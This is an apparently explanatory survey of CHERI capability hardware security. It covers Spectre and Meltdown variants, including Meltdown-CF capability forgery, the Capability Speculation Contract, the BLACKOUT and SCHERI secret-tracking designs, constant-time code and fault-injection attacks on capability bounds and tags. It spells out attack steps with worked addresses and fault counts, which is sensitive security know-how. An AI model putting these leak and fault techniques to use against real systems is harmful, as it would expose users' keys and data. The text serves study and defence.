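Suppose a web shop on a conventional processor keeps 16 one-byte discount codes at addresses 0xA000 to 0xA00F and a signing key at 0xA040. A customer's request includes the number of a discount code, and the shop's program checks that the number is below 16 before it reads the discount code. It then uses the discount code as an index into a second table, whose entries are 64 bytes apart. The attacker can send requests and also runs a separate program on the same processor. This program can read the second table.

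1. The attacker sends many valid numbers, so the processor comes to expect that the check will pass. The attacker then sends 64. While the processor waits for the limit to arrive from slow memory, it guesses that the check will pass again.
2. The program speculatively reads the byte at 0xA000 + 64, which is 0xA040, the first byte of the key. Suppose the byte is 83.
3. The program looks up entry 83 of the second table, which is 83 × 64 = 5,312 bytes from the start, and the processor copies that entry into the cache. The processor then finds that 64 is not below 16 and cancels everything after the check, but the copy stays in the cache.
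4. The attacker times a read of each of the 256 entries. Entry 83 arrives much faster than the others, so the first byte of the key must be 83.

The attacker sends 65, 66 and so on to get the rest of the key. The program has no memory-safety bug in the usual sense, because its check is correct and it never completes a read of the key.

On CHERI, the capability to the discount codes has base 0xA000 and top 0xA010. These bounds are in the same register as the address, so the processor doesn't need to predict them. If the processor checks them before it reads, the second step fails, regardless of what it predicted about the program's own check. Watson, Woodruff and colleagues (2018), in *Capability Hardware Enhanced RISC Instructions (CHERI)*, described this protection within weeks of the first attacks and called it an unexpected benefit. The protection requires that the processor finish its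 capability checks before an access has any effect on timing, and that it not predict the contents of capabilities.

### Why proofs about the instruction set do not cover this

An instruction set specification describes a processor that finishes each instruction before starting the next. It does not model cancelled speculative instructions, caches or timing. The proof that code on Morello cannot expand the set of capabilities it can reach is based on this specification. The proof applies to any processor that implements every instruction correctly, but such a processor can still leak a signing key through speculative execution.

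Fuchs separates the two kinds of failure with a simulator that follows only the specification. If an attack also works in the simulator, the processor's internal design is not the cause. Unlike the theft of the signing key, the request for another customer's invoice would work in the simulator.

### Spectre on CHERI-Toooba

The first systematic tests came from Fuchs, Woodruff and colleagues (2021), in *Developing a Test Suite for Transient-Execution Attacks*. Four Spectre attacks all worked against ordinary RISC-V code. Fuchs, Woodruff and colleagues, in *Fast and secure compartmentalisation on CHERI*, list the results for CHERI-Toooba, an open research processor that runs instructions out of order:

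| Attack | What goes wrong in the processor | Result with CHERI |
|---|---|---|
| Bounds-check bypass (Spectre-PHT) | It guesses the wrong way at a branch | Stopped in pure-capability code |
| Branch target (Spectre-BTB) | It guesses the wrong destination for a jump | Worked |
| Return address (Spectre-RSB) | It guesses the wrong place to return to | Worked |
| Store forwarding (Spectre-STL) | It guesses that a read does not depend on an earlier write | Worked |
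| Kernel memory (Meltdown-US) | It checks page permissions too late | Failed |
| Privileged register (Meltdown-GP) | It checks register permissions too late | Failed |

The branch-target and return-address attacks worked because CHERI-Toooba kept whole capabilities in the tables it uses to predict jumps and returns. A wrong prediction therefore supplied new bounds and permissions along with the wrong address. According to Fuchs, an attacker could use this to jump speculatively into the kernel and read data with a kernel capability.

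The store-forwarding attack stays within capability bounds. If a server overwrites an old password with zeros and then reads the same buffer, the processor may wrongly predict that the read does not depend on the write, do the read first, and briefly get the old password. The server's capability covers the buffer, whichever value the read returns. Zeroing memory before reuse is therefore a weaker defence against speculative reads than against completed ones.

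Even the result for the first attack applies only to pure-capability code, where each pointer has its own bounds, and to branches that guard against out-of-bounds access. If a branch checks whether a user is an administrator, a wrong guess by the processor may lead to data that the program's capabilities do cover. Watson and colleagues give the example of an access-control check in the kernel. Fuchs cites an attack by Shivakumar and colleagues in which the processor speculatively leaves an encryption function too early and exposes text that the function has not finished encrypting.

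### Two of the attacks on Morello

Henes, Muench and colleagues adapted the bounds-check and branch-target attacks to CheriBSD on Morello in *Talk: Transient-execution attacks on the CHERI Morello platform* (2025). Both attacks worked in hybrid and pure-capability code, which seems to contradict the first result on CHERI-Toooba.

The difference lies in the bounds. In the first pure-capability version on Morello, the capability that the program used speculatively also covered the secret. Henes and colleagues then narrowed its bounds to exclude the secret, without moving the secret in memory, and the attack recovered nothing. The CHERI-Toooba test also relied on bounds that excluded the secret. Bounds therefore limited the attack on both processors, but only as tightly as software had set them. If a pool allocator returns capabilities to its whole block, or a structure holds a secret next to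 a buffer, a speculative attacker can reach the same extra memory as an ordinary overflow.

Henes and colleagues also tried to manipulate capabilities during speculation. They recovered correspondingly less data when they narrowed a capability, and none when they tried to widen one or use an invalid one. In another test, the program set up a capability only if a check passed. The processor mispredicted that the check would pass, set up the capability and leaked the secret through it. This looks like ordinary branch misprediction, since the program would have been entitled to that capability if the check had passed.

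Henes and colleagues suggest that the branch-target attack works because Morello stores whole capabilities in its branch predictor, as CHERI-Toooba did. Fuchs instead describes Morello as predicting only the address of a jump and keeping bounds in a separate table. The attack does not show which account is correct, because misdirected code can leak a secret through capabilities already in the victim's registers.

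The Morello results are preliminary. Henes and colleagues had not yet tried the return-address attack, and they left Meltdown for later. Finding no vulnerability on Morello would also be weak evidence about other chips, because Morello was not designed to resist speculative attacks. Someone replying on Arm's developer forum pointed out that engineers had fitted CHERI to an existing processor on a tight schedule. A later commercial product would probably speculate quite differently.

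### Meltdown-CF: using a forged capability before the check

The two older Meltdown attacks failed on CHERI-Toooba, but a new one succeeded. In *Safe Speculation for CHERI* (2024), Fuchs, Woodruff and colleagues call it Meltdown-CF, short for "capability forgery".

CHERI has an instruction that turns plain data into a capability. The program has to supply a valid capability with at least as much authority as the new one would have, and the processor compares the two. CHERI-Toooba produced the new capability with its tag already set and passed it to any instructions waiting for it. It made the full comparison in the next stage, one clock cycle later.

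If the comparison failed, the processor recorded an exception but raised it only when the instruction was next in line to take permanent effect. Until then, later instructions could read memory through a capability that should never have existed. Instructions that narrow bounds had the same flaw, so an attacker could briefly widen a capability. Two other instructions let an attacker briefly use a sealed capability without the authority to unseal it.

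An exception would normally end the attacker's program. Fuchs and colleagues avoided this, as earlier Meltdown attacks had, by putting the forgery after a mispredicted branch. When the processor detected the misprediction, it cancelled both the forgery and the exception, but the cache already held a trace of the secret.

In a demonstration of the attack on CheriBSD, one protection domain read a secret from another in the same address space without having a capability to that domain's memory. It read about 1.4 bytes per second with no errors. At that rate, reading a 32-byte key takes about 23 seconds.

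The processor ran at 50 MHz on an FPGA, a reconfigurable chip used here to test the design. Fuchs expects the attack to be much faster on a commercial processor. The original Meltdown attack read kernel memory at hundreds of kilobytes per second.

Meltdown-CF is more serious for CHERI than the Spectre attacks that worked, because the attacker does not need suitable code in the victim. Any code running in a compartment can forge a capability to an address of its choice elsewhere in the program. Compartments on a vulnerable processor no longer keep data confidential, though they can still prevent an attacker from changing it, because the processor discards speculative writes.

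### Clearing the tag instead of raising an exception

The flaw arose partly from the instruction set. At the time, CHERI-RISC-V required the processor to raise an exception when a program tried to create a capability with too much authority. Processors commonly record an exception and let other work continue until the failed instruction reaches the end of the pipeline, the series of stages each instruction passes through. A designer who followed this practice could easily repeat CHERI-Toooba's mistake.

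Fuchs and colleagues proposed that the instruction should instead return a result with its tag cleared. Suppose a program has a capability to 16 bytes and asks for one to 32 bytes. Under the old rule, the processor could pass on a valid 32-byte capability and handle the exception later. Under the new rule, the tag is part of the result, so the natural design compares the bounds first and passes on an untagged value.

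On CHERI-Toooba, the change removed every known case of Meltdown-CF without adding clock cycles, and the amount of hardware barely changed. A much faster processor might need several cycles for these instructions. Morello already uses several cycles for them, and its specification already cleared tags, though for consistency with Arm's other instructions and not as a defence against speculation. This fits with the result that Henes and colleagues tried to widen capabilities on Morello and failed.

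RISC-V's draft specification now includes the tag-clearing rule. RISC-V International revised the draft again for version 0.9.8 after an architecture review, and it now defines a base instruction set, RVY, that every CHERI processor for RISC-V must support. The specification was still a draft in late May 2026, when *Introduce initial support for RVY (CHERI)* (2026) added most of the base instructions to LLVM, a widely used compiler toolkit. The code followed version 0.9.8.2, the latest version at the time.

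The rule encourages safe designs but does not guarantee them. It describes an instruction's final result, so a processor could pass on a tagged capability for one cycle, correct it in the next and still follow the specification. Preventing this requires a rule about speculation.

### The Capability Speculation Contract

Fuchs and colleagues propose such a rule, the Capability Speculation Contract:

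> Every instruction or data access that a processor issues in speculation must have the ...

A register's value counts as committed once the processor can no longer cancel the instruction that produced it. An access counts as issued once its address selects data anywhere in the memory system, including the cache and the queues in front of it. The second condition uses the same closure that determines what a compartment can reach, except that the starting set, *R*₀, now contains only capabilities in committed registers. This excludes any capability that exists only because of a misprediction.

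The contract allows the processor to create a false capability briefly, as long as the processor does not use that capability to access memory. This gives designers some freedom to pass results on early. The restriction on memory access also means that nobody has to list every possible side channel, because a secret that never enters the processor cannot leave a trace there.

The data part of the contract covers loads and stores. The processor must check bounds and permissions before each access, and the capability must derive from a valid one. These checks can run alongside virtual address translation, which has to succeed before the access anyway.

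The instruction part covers the code that the processor runs speculatively. It is harder to enforce because the processor predicts the next address before it knows much about the instructions that lead there. The tests therefore count a violation only if the processor executes a forbidden instruction, not if it merely fetches one. This criterion is weaker than the contract's wording, which covers every instruction access, and is safe only if fetching and decoding do not reveal what the memory contains.

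A program can copy the program counter's capability into an ordinary register and load data through it. If the processor wrongly predicts a program counter with another compartment's bounds, it may then read that compartment's data.

The contract would rule out Meltdown-CF and the worst branch-target and return-address attacks, in which the processor gains another domain's authority. It does not stop a jump to the wrong code if the program could legitimately reach that code. It also does not stop the store-forwarding attack, because the program has a valid capability to the memory throughout. Other designs, such as *SCHERI* (2026), address secrets that a program is allowed to read, which the contract does not cover.

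### Testing and enforcing the contract

To test the data part, Fuchs and colleagues ran random sequences of capability instructions on CHERI-Toooba. Before each sequence, they emptied the caches, gave the processor a capability to a single word of memory and loaded that word. Every permitted load would then find the word in the cache. If the processor's counter showed an unexpected cache miss at the end, the processor had tried to read other memory.

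Of 2,000 sequences, 2.55 percent, or 51, exposed a violation:

| Operation | What the processor briefly allowed | Share of sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Build a capability from data | A forged capability | 0.10% |
| Set bounds (three versions) | Wider bounds than the original's | 0.45% |
| Unseal a capability | Unsealing without authority | 0.20% |
| Jump through a sealed pair | Use of a sealed capability | 1.80% |

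These shares do not measure how easy each flaw is to exploit. The last share is high partly because of how the testing tool simplifies the failures it finds.

The test for the instruction part trained the branch predictor with jumps under wide program counter bounds, then narrowed the bounds and ran similar jumps. In 0.35 percent of 2,000 runs, CHERI-Toooba executed code with the old, wide bounds. Fuchs and colleagues also inspected the processor's source code and found no further causes, but they note that the tests were not exhaustive. The contract exists only in prose so far, and proving that a processor obeys it would require a formal version.

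Clearing tags was enough to enforce the data part on CHERI-Toooba. For the instruction part, Fuchs and colleagues removed the bounds from the branch predictor and kept a single copy of them in a register. The processor now predicts that a jump will leave the program counter's bounds unchanged. If the prediction is wrong, it discards the instructions that follow the jump and starts again with the correct bounds.

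This design, called SinglePCC, increased running time by 3.43 percent on average across nine standard benchmarks. On Morello, the overhead was 10.7 percent, the difference between pure-capability code and the benchmark build described earlier. SinglePCC also removed more than 15 percent of the logic that CHERI had added to the processor.

Morello's protection is also partial. It prevents code from reading data through a wrongly predicted program counter, but the processor may still execute instructions at the wrong address. Nobody intended this protection as a defence, so the 10.7 percent figure reflects the prototype's hurried design more than the overhead of safe speculation.

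SinglePCC slowed the benchmarks less than Morello's approach because they rarely jumped between libraries but often ran instructions that read the program counter's bounds, which must wait on Morello. This held even though restarting the pipeline takes much longer than one of Morello's short waits. Only one benchmark needed more than two extra restarts per thousand instructions, and only that one slowed down by more than 5 percent. A program that constantly calls between small compartments could slow down more. Fuchs and colleagues think a processor could roughly halve the overhead by predicting which jumps change the bounds and pausing there instead of restarting.

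### Predictors that compartments share

The contract limits what a processor may access after a wrong guess, but not who can cause that wrong guess. Compartments in the same program normally share the processor's predictors. In the photo-sharing server, an attacker who controls the picture decoder could train the branch predictor with the decoder's own jumps. The processor might then apply that training to a jump in the signing compartment and speculatively run the wrong part of that compartment's code. That code would run with the signing compartment's capabilities, so every access could comply with the contract.

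In 2018, Watson and colleagues proposed giving each compartment a number so that the processor could keep each compartment's predictions separate. Fuchs built two versions of this for CHERI-Toooba. One divides each predictor into partitions, one per compartment, which guarantees each compartment some space. The other shares the table of jump destinations but labels each entry with a compartment's number, and the processor ignores entries labelled for other compartments. This lets a busy compartment use more of the table than a partition would allow.

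Labels may also leave a small leak. When one compartment's entries push out another's, the second compartment's jumps can become slower, and its code may be able to detect the change. Watson and colleagues knew of no attack that used this, but they warned that attackers have often extracted information from very weak signals.

The prototypes had room for two, four or eight compartments at once. When another compartment needs space, the processor picks an existing one at random and erases its predictions in a single cycle. Fuchs tested the design with nginx and its six libraries. With eight partitions, 1,000 page requests took 137.46 seconds, compared with 137.98 seconds for compartments that shared their predictors. The other configurations also showed no real slowdown.

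This result is encouraging, but nginx probably spent most of its time on other work, and its libraries fit into eight partitions. A browser with more than 500 compartments would keep erasing predictions it was about to need. Fuchs also judged that more than four partitions took up too much hardware in the prototype.

The prototype was not yet secure either, because any user program could write to the special register that identified the running compartment. A malicious compartment could therefore have selected its victim's predictions. Fuchs considered the prototype sufficient for measuring performance. Even a finished version would not protect a compartment from wrong predictions that an attacker causes through the compartment's own inputs, as in the theft of the web shop's key.

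### Switching between compartments

When the processor switches compartments, it may still be finishing instructions from one while it starts on the next. For that short time, each compartment may be able to train or observe the other's predictor. The processor may also enter a compartment speculatively before the previous one has cleared its secrets from the registers, or jump to the wrong side of the boundary.

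A barrier instruction, which makes the processor finish earlier work before continuing, would prevent this. On Morello, however, Fuchs measured up to 94 cycles for one kind of barrier, which is longer than the whole routine that switches between library compartments (about 59 cycles). On CHERI-Toooba, writing to the special register has a similar effect to a barrier and added about 42 cycles to each call and return.

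Fuchs therefore proposes to store the compartment's number in every capability. A capability works only if its number matches the program counter's or is zero, which marks it as shared. Suppose compartment 5 calls compartment 9 and leaves a capability in a register. The leftover capability stops working as soon as the program counter's number changes to 9, even speculatively. The processor detects the switch from the jump itself and does not need a separate register. Plain data in the registers remains readable, so the caller still has to clear any secrets there.

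In tests, this added no measurable time to a switch. But the checks were turned off in the hardware during those measurements because existing software could not yet run with them. Fuchs had also not tested the scheme with separate predictors.

The compartment number also takes up space in the capability. The prototype makes room for a ten-bit number by shortening the object type from 18 bits to 8, which reduces the number of possible object types from 262,144 to 256. Ten bits allow 1,023 compartment numbers besides zero. Watson and colleagues had suggested at least 24 bits, which would allow more than 16 million. With only ten bits, a large system would have to reuse numbers. Before each reuse, it would have to make the old compartment's capabilities inaccessible, or the new compartment could use any that it found.

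## Timing leaks of data a program is allowed to read

The Capability Speculation Contract keeps a program from reading memory outside its compartment, even when the processor mispredicts, but it does not protect secrets inside the compartment. An encryption library must read its key, and the key can affect how long the library takes or what it leaves in the cache. An attacker who measures either may be able to work out the key.

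*SCHERI*, a processor design that Song, Davoli and colleagues published in September 2026, separates two goals that usually need different defences. The first is for the processor to keep code that may be malicious inside its compartment, away from secrets it has no right to. The second is to stop others from learning a secret through side channels when honest code has to compute with it.

### A table lookup that gives away its index

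This kind of leak does not require speculation. Some encryption programs use a lookup table to replace one value with another. Suppose a program's table starts at 0xB000 and has 256 four-byte entries, and the program looks up the entry for a secret byte *s*. The program's capability to the table has base 0xB000 and top 0xB400.

If *s* is 83, the program reads four bytes at 0xB000 + 4 × 83, which is 0xB14C. If *s* is 255, the largest possible value, the read ends at 0xB400. CHERI therefore allows every lookup. Tighter bounds would break the program, because it may need any entry.

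The cache copies memory in larger blocks, called lines. Reineke (2026), in *Foundations of Hardware-Software Leakage Contracts*, uses the example of 32-byte lines, each of which would hold eight of these entries. Counting from zero, the lookup brings in line number

> ⌊4*s* / 32⌋ = ⌊*s* / 8⌋

of the table. For 83 this is line 10, so an attacker who learns the line number knows that *s* is between 80 and 87.

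Reineke describes a program that reads a location that depends on a secret, then a location that the attacker chooses. If the cache starts empty, the second read is fast only when both locations are in the same cache line. The attacker can try different locations and time each run, without a capability to the program's memory.

The attacker learns five of the eight bits of *s*. If the program looked up all 16 bytes of a key directly in this way, the number of possible keys would fall from 2^128 to 2^48, which is few enough for the attacker to try them all.

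### Constant-time code

The usual defence is constant-time code, which *DALC-CT* (2026) describes as code that avoids branches, memory accesses and arithmetic whose timing could depend on the data. Despite the name, the code's running time may still vary for reasons unrelated to the secret.

A constant-time version of the lookup reads all 256 entries every time and uses arithmetic to keep the right one. For each entry *x*, the program sets *c* to 1 if this is the entry it wants and to 0 otherwise, without branching. It then replaces its result so far, *r*, with

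> *c* × *x* + (1 − *c*) × *r*.

Every run reads the same cache lines in the same order, so the cache's contents no longer depend on *s*. This takes 256 reads instead of one.

Arithmetic can also leak data, because some processors multiply by zero faster than by other numbers. In another of Reineke's examples, a division takes 32 cycles, but only one if the divisor is 0 or 1. Instruction set specifications omit such timing details, and manufacturers do not publish enough of them for programmers to be sure their code is safe.

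Reineke discusses leakage contracts as a remedy. Such a contract lists what each instruction may reveal, such as the address of every memory access. Programmers can then keep secrets out of anything on the list, and chip designers must not introduce any other leaks. The Capability Speculation Contract is a narrower leakage contract.

Compilers can also turn arithmetic written to avoid branches back into a branch. *BLACKOUT* (ElAtali, Gülmez and colleagues, 2025) describes a case found during tests of a hardware defence. CHERI's version of the Clang compiler added a secret-dependent branch to an implementation of Curve25519, a method for agreeing on encryption keys. The implementation came from a library whose source code had been formally verified. An earlier evaluation of the same code, with a different compiler, did not report such a branch.

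A mistake like this doesn't crash the program or change its output, so ordinary testing is unlikely to find it. ElAtali and colleagues cite a list of 55 tools for checking constant-time code, but note that many are hard to use and raise a lot of false alarms.

### How speculation undoes it

Constant-time code does not leak secrets through timing on the paths the program actually takes. After a misprediction, the processor may speculatively execute a different path while secrets are still in its registers, and that path may leak them.

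In an example from *SCHERI*, a function loads a secret from the stack into a register and then calls a second function. When the second function finishes, the processor wrongly predicts where it will return. The processor then continues in code where that register should hold an ordinary number, and uses the secret as an offset for a read from the stack. If the secret is 83, the processor reads 83 bytes beyond the stack pointer and leaves a trace of that address in the cache.

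A processor can do all this and still obey the Capability Speculation Contract, because the stack capability is in a committed register, the program was allowed to load the secret, and the second read can be within the stack's bounds. The contract does limit the attacker to secrets the program can reach.

### BLACKOUT marks secrets in the hardware

BLACKOUT extends CHERI-Toooba so that the processor tracks which values are secret. The programmer marks a variable as secret in the source code, or requests secret memory from a special allocator. The program then receives a blinded capability, which gives access to the data but makes the processor treat it as secret.

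Blinding uses a previously spare permission bit. An ordinary capability has this permission, and removing it makes the capability blinded. A program can't turn a blinded capability back into an ordinary one, because a capability's authority never grows.

Each register also gets one extra bit to record whether its contents are secret. The mark spreads as follows:

| Operation | What the processor does |
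|---|---|
| Load through a blinded capability | Marks the loaded value as secret |
| Arithmetic or logic | Marks the result if either input is secret |
| Store a secret through a blinded capability | Allows it |
| Store a secret through an ordinary capability | Raises a fault |
| Load or store at a secret address | Raises a fault |
| Branch or jump that depends on a secret | Raises a fault |

In the table lookup, *s* has the mark, so 4*s* and the address 0xB000 + 4*s* have it too. The processor refuses the load before it can affect the cache. The constant-time version runs normally because it uses the secret only in arithmetic. BLACKOUT would also stop the Curve25519 program at the branch that the compiler added.

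This turns a silent leak into a crash, which is much easier to notice, but a service could pass its tests and still crash in use. If a variable receives secret data only on a rarely used path, the compiler may accept a later branch on that variable, and the program will fault only when it takes that path.

During speculation, the processor delays the fault until it knows that the instruction was needed. Meanwhile, it replaces secret values with zeros before they reach components such as the branch predictor.

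Memory has no secrecy marks, so a value gets its mark back only when the program loads it through a blinded capability. Ordinary capabilities must therefore not cover the same bytes. BLACKOUT relies on revocation to remove old capabilities, and it zeros secret memory when the program finishes with it.

A program also has to release results, such as an encrypted message. ElAtali and colleagues suggest an allocator that returns two capabilities to the same result area, a blinded one for writing and an ordinary read-only one. This deliberately breaks the rule against overlap, and a programmer who writes the wrong data there will reveal it.

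### What BLACKOUT costs

The extra hardware increased the processor's logic by 1.2 percent and its power consumption by 5.3 percent. ElAtali and colleagues ran five small constant-time programs on CheriBSD, including a sort, a matrix multiplication and a simple neural network. On average, the programs took 1.5 percent longer than their ordinary pure-capability versions. Binary search slowed the most, by 4.5 percent, mostly because of time spent zeroing memory. Two cryptographic routines showed no measurable slowdown.

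Code protected by both CHERI and BLACKOUT had an average overhead of 23.5 percent compared with code that had neither. Nearly all of this overhead came from CHERI, partly because of inefficiencies in the compiler and in the software that starts programs.

These figures are encouraging, since earlier designs that tracked secrets in hardware had overheads of 8 to 35 percent even in the best cases. But the figures exclude the slowdown from constant-time programming, because every version of the test programs was already constant-time. A developer who has to replace one table lookup with 256 will see a much larger slowdown in that part of the program.

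Adapting each of the five programs took one to five lines of code, and CheriBSD needed about 100. This is very little work, but only for programs whose developers had already separated the secret data from the rest.

### How secrets on the stack lost their mark

In its designers' own tests, BLACKOUT stopped all four Spectre attacks in the CHERI-Toooba test suite, including the three that worked on the unmodified processor. ElAtali and colleagues also ran a binary search twice with different secret data and found no difference in the internal signals that could have revealed that data. They left a formal model of the design to future work.

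When Song and colleagues built such a model, they found a problem with the stack. A function's secret and public variables share the stack, and the ordinary stack capability covers all of it. BLACKOUT therefore exempts the stack from its rule against overlap. The compiler ensures that the program reaches a secret variable only through a separate blinded capability, but it controls only the path that the program really takes, and the processor can leave that path during speculation.

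Saved registers need another exception. When a function runs out of registers, the compiler saves some of their contents on the stack through the stack capability. To save a secret, BLACKOUT stores the eight-byte value and an eight-byte marker as a 16-byte record and sets the record's tag. If the program reloads all 16 bytes as a capability, the processor recognises the marker and marks the value as secret again, but it does not check for the marker if the program loads only the first eight bytes.

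Song and colleagues identified five ways in which a secret might lose its mark:

| Weakness | Finding |
|---|---|
| An ordinary eight-byte load reads a saved secret and ignores its marker | Demonstrated |
| Something damages the marker or clears the tag before the reload | Not exploitable on the current prototype |
| A load through the stack capability reads a secret variable | Demonstrated |
| A load reads an old secret because speculation skips the write that should have replaced it | Likely exploitable with more work |
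| A load reads a secret through another ordinary capability derived from the stack capability | Likely exploitable with more work |

Both demonstrations ran on the BLACKOUT prototype and used a wrongly predicted return. In the first, the victim saved a register containing a secret on the stack and called another function. The processor then speculatively returned to the attacker's code, which loaded the secret as if it were public and used it as an offset for a second load. The second demonstration did the same with a secret local variable.

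An attack involving the damaged marker would need a kind of speculation that the prototype lacks, but Song and colleagues believe that future versions of BLACKOUT could be vulnerable.

These attacks are consistent with BLACKOUT's earlier results. In the earlier tests, ElAtali and colleagues added a single instruction to blind each secret, so the attack apparently also read it through a blinded capability. The new attacks read the same kind of secret in a different way. BLACKOUT is a research prototype, so nobody was relying on it, and Song and colleagues told its designers about the flaws before submitting their paper.

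### SCHERI treats the stack as secret

SCHERI reverses BLACKOUT's treatment of the stack. It treats the stack capability as secret from the start, along with every value the program loads through it, except those the hardware has explicitly marked as public. A public value gets a record with a special marker and a tag, similar to BLACKOUT's record for secrets.

If the processor misses this marker, it treats a public value as secret, which may slow the program but reveals nothing. An attacker can't forge the record, because only the hardware can set its tag. Writing a secret over part of the record clears the tag, so the secret can't end up marked as public.

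If the processor treated every pointer reloaded from the stack as secret, it could not use those pointers speculatively, and ordinary programs would slow down. SCHERI therefore keeps two marks for each capability, one for the data it points to and one for the pointer itself. When a program stores a capability, the processor packs the second mark into the stored copy, then restores the mark when the program reloads the capability.

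SCHERI and BLACKOUT also differ in what they do when a running program uses a secret as an address or branches on it. BLACKOUT raises a fault, while SCHERI makes the instruction wait until every earlier instruction has finished and the processor is no longer relying on a prediction. In the wrong-return attack, the secret 83 keeps its mark when the misdirected code loads it, so the second load has to wait. The processor then detects the misprediction and discards that load before it touches the cache.

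The original table lookup would also wait, but it would then leak *s*. Song and colleagues chose this behavior deliberately. SCHERI is meant to keep constant-time programs safe from speculation, while BLACKOUT is also meant to catch programs that are not constant-time. A programmer who copies a key into public memory by mistake gets no warning from SCHERI, which treats the key as public from then on.

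### What the proof guarantees

Let *A* and *B* be two starting states of the same program, perhaps with different secrets, and let the caches and predictors start out the same in both. SCHERI's main theorem is that

> if *P*(*A*) = *P*(*B*) and *L*(*A*) = *L*(*B*), then *H*(*A*) = *H*(*B*).

Here *P* is the public data. *L* is what the program reveals when the processor runs one instruction at a time without speculation: the address of each load and store, the direction of each branch, the target of each jump and anything the program writes to public memory. *H* is what an attacker can observe on SCHERI's hardware with speculation.

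The theorem means that if two runs with the same public data look the same to the attacker without speculation, they also look the same with it. A constant-time program has the same *L* for every value of its key, so the attacker learns nothing about the key. The original table lookup has a different *L* for different values of *s*, so the theorem does not rule out a leak of *s*.

The result holds however the processor in the model predicts jumps or orders its instructions, which makes it much stronger than a test against a few known attacks. But it depends on several assumptions:

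| Assumption | Example of what falls outside it |
|---|---|
| Every secret has the right mark at the start | A key that the programmer forgot to mark |
| Secret and public capabilities never cover the same memory | A result area with one capability of each kind, as in BLACKOUT |
| No memory is both writable and executable | A just-in-time compiler with separate capabilities for writing and running code |
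| The program never seals or unseals a capability | A call between compartments through sealed capabilities |
| No new secrets arrive while the program runs | A password that a user enters later |

The proof's omission of sealing matters most for CHERI, because compartments rely on sealing to call one another. The proof therefore covers a constant-time routine, such as an encryption function, much better than an application with many compartments.

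The model also assumes that ordinary arithmetic reveals nothing about its inputs. A real chip would need instructions that take the same time for all values, at least when they handle secrets. BLACKOUT also depends on this and assumes that the processor has a mode that guarantees it. Some manufacturers now offer such modes.

SCHERI is a formal model. Song and colleagues have not reported a hardware version, so its effect on speed, chip area and power is unknown. BLACKOUT's 1.5 percent is a poor guide to SCHERI's overhead, because SCHERI makes instructions wait where BLACKOUT does not, and its record for each public value takes up twice as much memory as the value itself. Song and colleagues leave more efficient storage of these records to future work.

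Neither design covers attackers who measure a device's power consumption, and SCHERI also explicitly excludes electromagnetic signals. A constant-time program runs the same instructions at the same addresses for every key, but the chip's power consumption can still depend on the values it processes. This leak matters little for a server in a locked building, but much more for a payment terminal that an attacker can take home and connect to measuring equipment.

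## Physical faults in the capability hardware

An attacker who takes a payment terminal home may be able to change a stored bit or make the processor skip a step by disturbing the power supply or aiming a laser at the chip. CHERI's guarantees assume that this does not happen, because they depend on intact tags and bounds, on the processor carrying out every check, and on a correct record of which heap memory is free.

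Eva Sophia Schreyer tested these assumptions in *CHERI under Fault Injection*, a thesis written at Ericsson and submitted in July 2026. Schreyer knew of no earlier experiment that measured how well CHERI resists deliberate faults.

### What one changed bit can do

In pure-capability code, the payment terminal's capability for the shop's name runs from 0x9000 to 0x9020, just below the refund limit and the signing key. If a fault flips the bit worth 64 in the stored top, the top becomes 0x9060. The capability then covers 96 bytes instead of 32, including the refund limit and the key. A 33-byte name can then raise the limit, just as it could in hybrid code.

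A fault that changes a capability's bounds leaves its tag set, because the hardware clears a tag only when a program writes ordinary data. RISC-V's optional checks for malformed capabilities would not detect the change either, because the new bounds are well formed.

Changing a 1 to a 0 can also widen the bounds. For a small object, a capability stores only the low 12 bits of the top, and the processor works out the rest from the base. In one of Schreyer's tests, the base of a 16-byte buffer ended in the hexadecimal digits F00 and the top in F10. The fault lowered the stored top by 512, to D10. Because D10 is lower than F00, the processor placed the top in the next 4,096-byte block, which raised it by 4,096 − 512 = 3,584 bytes.

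A fault in a tag can do more damage. Suppose the attacker sends the terminal 16 bytes laid out like a capability, with an address, bounds and permissions the attacker chose. The bytes are harmless only because their tag is 0. If a fault sets the tag to 1, the processor accepts them as a capability. Schreyer tried a milder version, in which one process sent a genuine capability to another through a pipe, which carries bytes but not tags. The receiving process crashed when it used the untagged pointer, but could read memory through it after a fault restored the tag.

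A fault can also disrupt the bounds check without changing the capability. If the processor skips the check but still carries out the store, the bounds have no effect, and CHERI keeps no record that would reveal the omission. Such a fault affects a single instruction, whereas a changed bit in memory stays until something overwrites it or the system restarts. It is also the hardest kind to assess with an emulator. The check and the store belong to the same instruction, so a disturbance that skips the whole instruction also prevents the store. Schreyer thinks established methods could skip only the check, but did not test this on a real processor.

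Revocation relies on a bitmap that marks freed memory. If a fault clears an object's mark before the revocation sweep, the sweep leaves old capabilities to the object valid, but the allocator still reuses the memory. An attacker can then use an old capability to access the new object in that memory, without widening or forging a capability.

### Four attacks in an emulator

Schreyer ran CheriBSD on QEMU, a program that imitates a processor, and added instructions that flip a chosen bit or skip a check. The test programs were all pure-capability code for RISC-V, and they triggered most of the faults themselves at the right moment. Four kinds of attack worked:

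| Attack | Fewest faults | What the faults changed |
|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow | 1 | The buffer's bounds |
| Data-only attack | 1 | The buffer's bounds |
| Control-flow hijack | 1 or 2 | The buffer's bounds and, in one version, a return address's tag |
| Use after free | 1 | The revocation bitmap |

Each of these attacks needs an ordinary memory bug in the program as well as a fault, because the fault only removes the CHERI protection that would have stopped the attacker from exploiting the bug. A conventional machine lacks that protection, so the same attacks would not need a fault there.

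In the data-only attack, a variable directly after a 16-byte buffer recorded whether the user had access. One flipped bit widened the buffer's bounds, and the seventeenth byte of input then changed the variable. The variable was a plain number, so the attacker had no tag to restore.

Hijacking the program's control flow was harder. In the first attempt, the overflow reached the saved return address, but writing ordinary bytes over it cleared its tag, so the program crashed when it tried to return. A second fault solved this by restoring the tag after the program had reloaded the address and before it jumped. The return address is a sentry, so the attacker can't edit it with capability instructions and keep the tag. But the attacker can instead replace it with another valid code capability, using a copy that preserves tags, and this needs only the fault in the bounds.

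One fault is an optimistic estimate, though, because the test program created the replacement capability itself and copied it to the right place. Schreyer found that a real attacker could get a code capability from a table in which the dynamic linker stores pointers to library functions. Copying it over the return address is harder. To redirect a copy that the program already makes, the attacker has to change the capabilities that the copy uses, and ordinary writes clear their tags. Restoring a tag takes another fault, so two faults is the safer estimate.

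If the attacker skips checks instead of widening the bounds, every store outside the buffer needs its own fault. Suppose the return address is *d* bytes from the start of a *b*-byte buffer, and the program writes *g* bytes at a time. The attack then needs

> (*d* − *b*) / *g* + 1

faults, the last of them for the return address itself. In the test program, *d* was 96 and *b* was 16, which gives 11 faults for eight-byte writes and 81 for single bytes. One fault is enough if the return address comes directly after the buffer.

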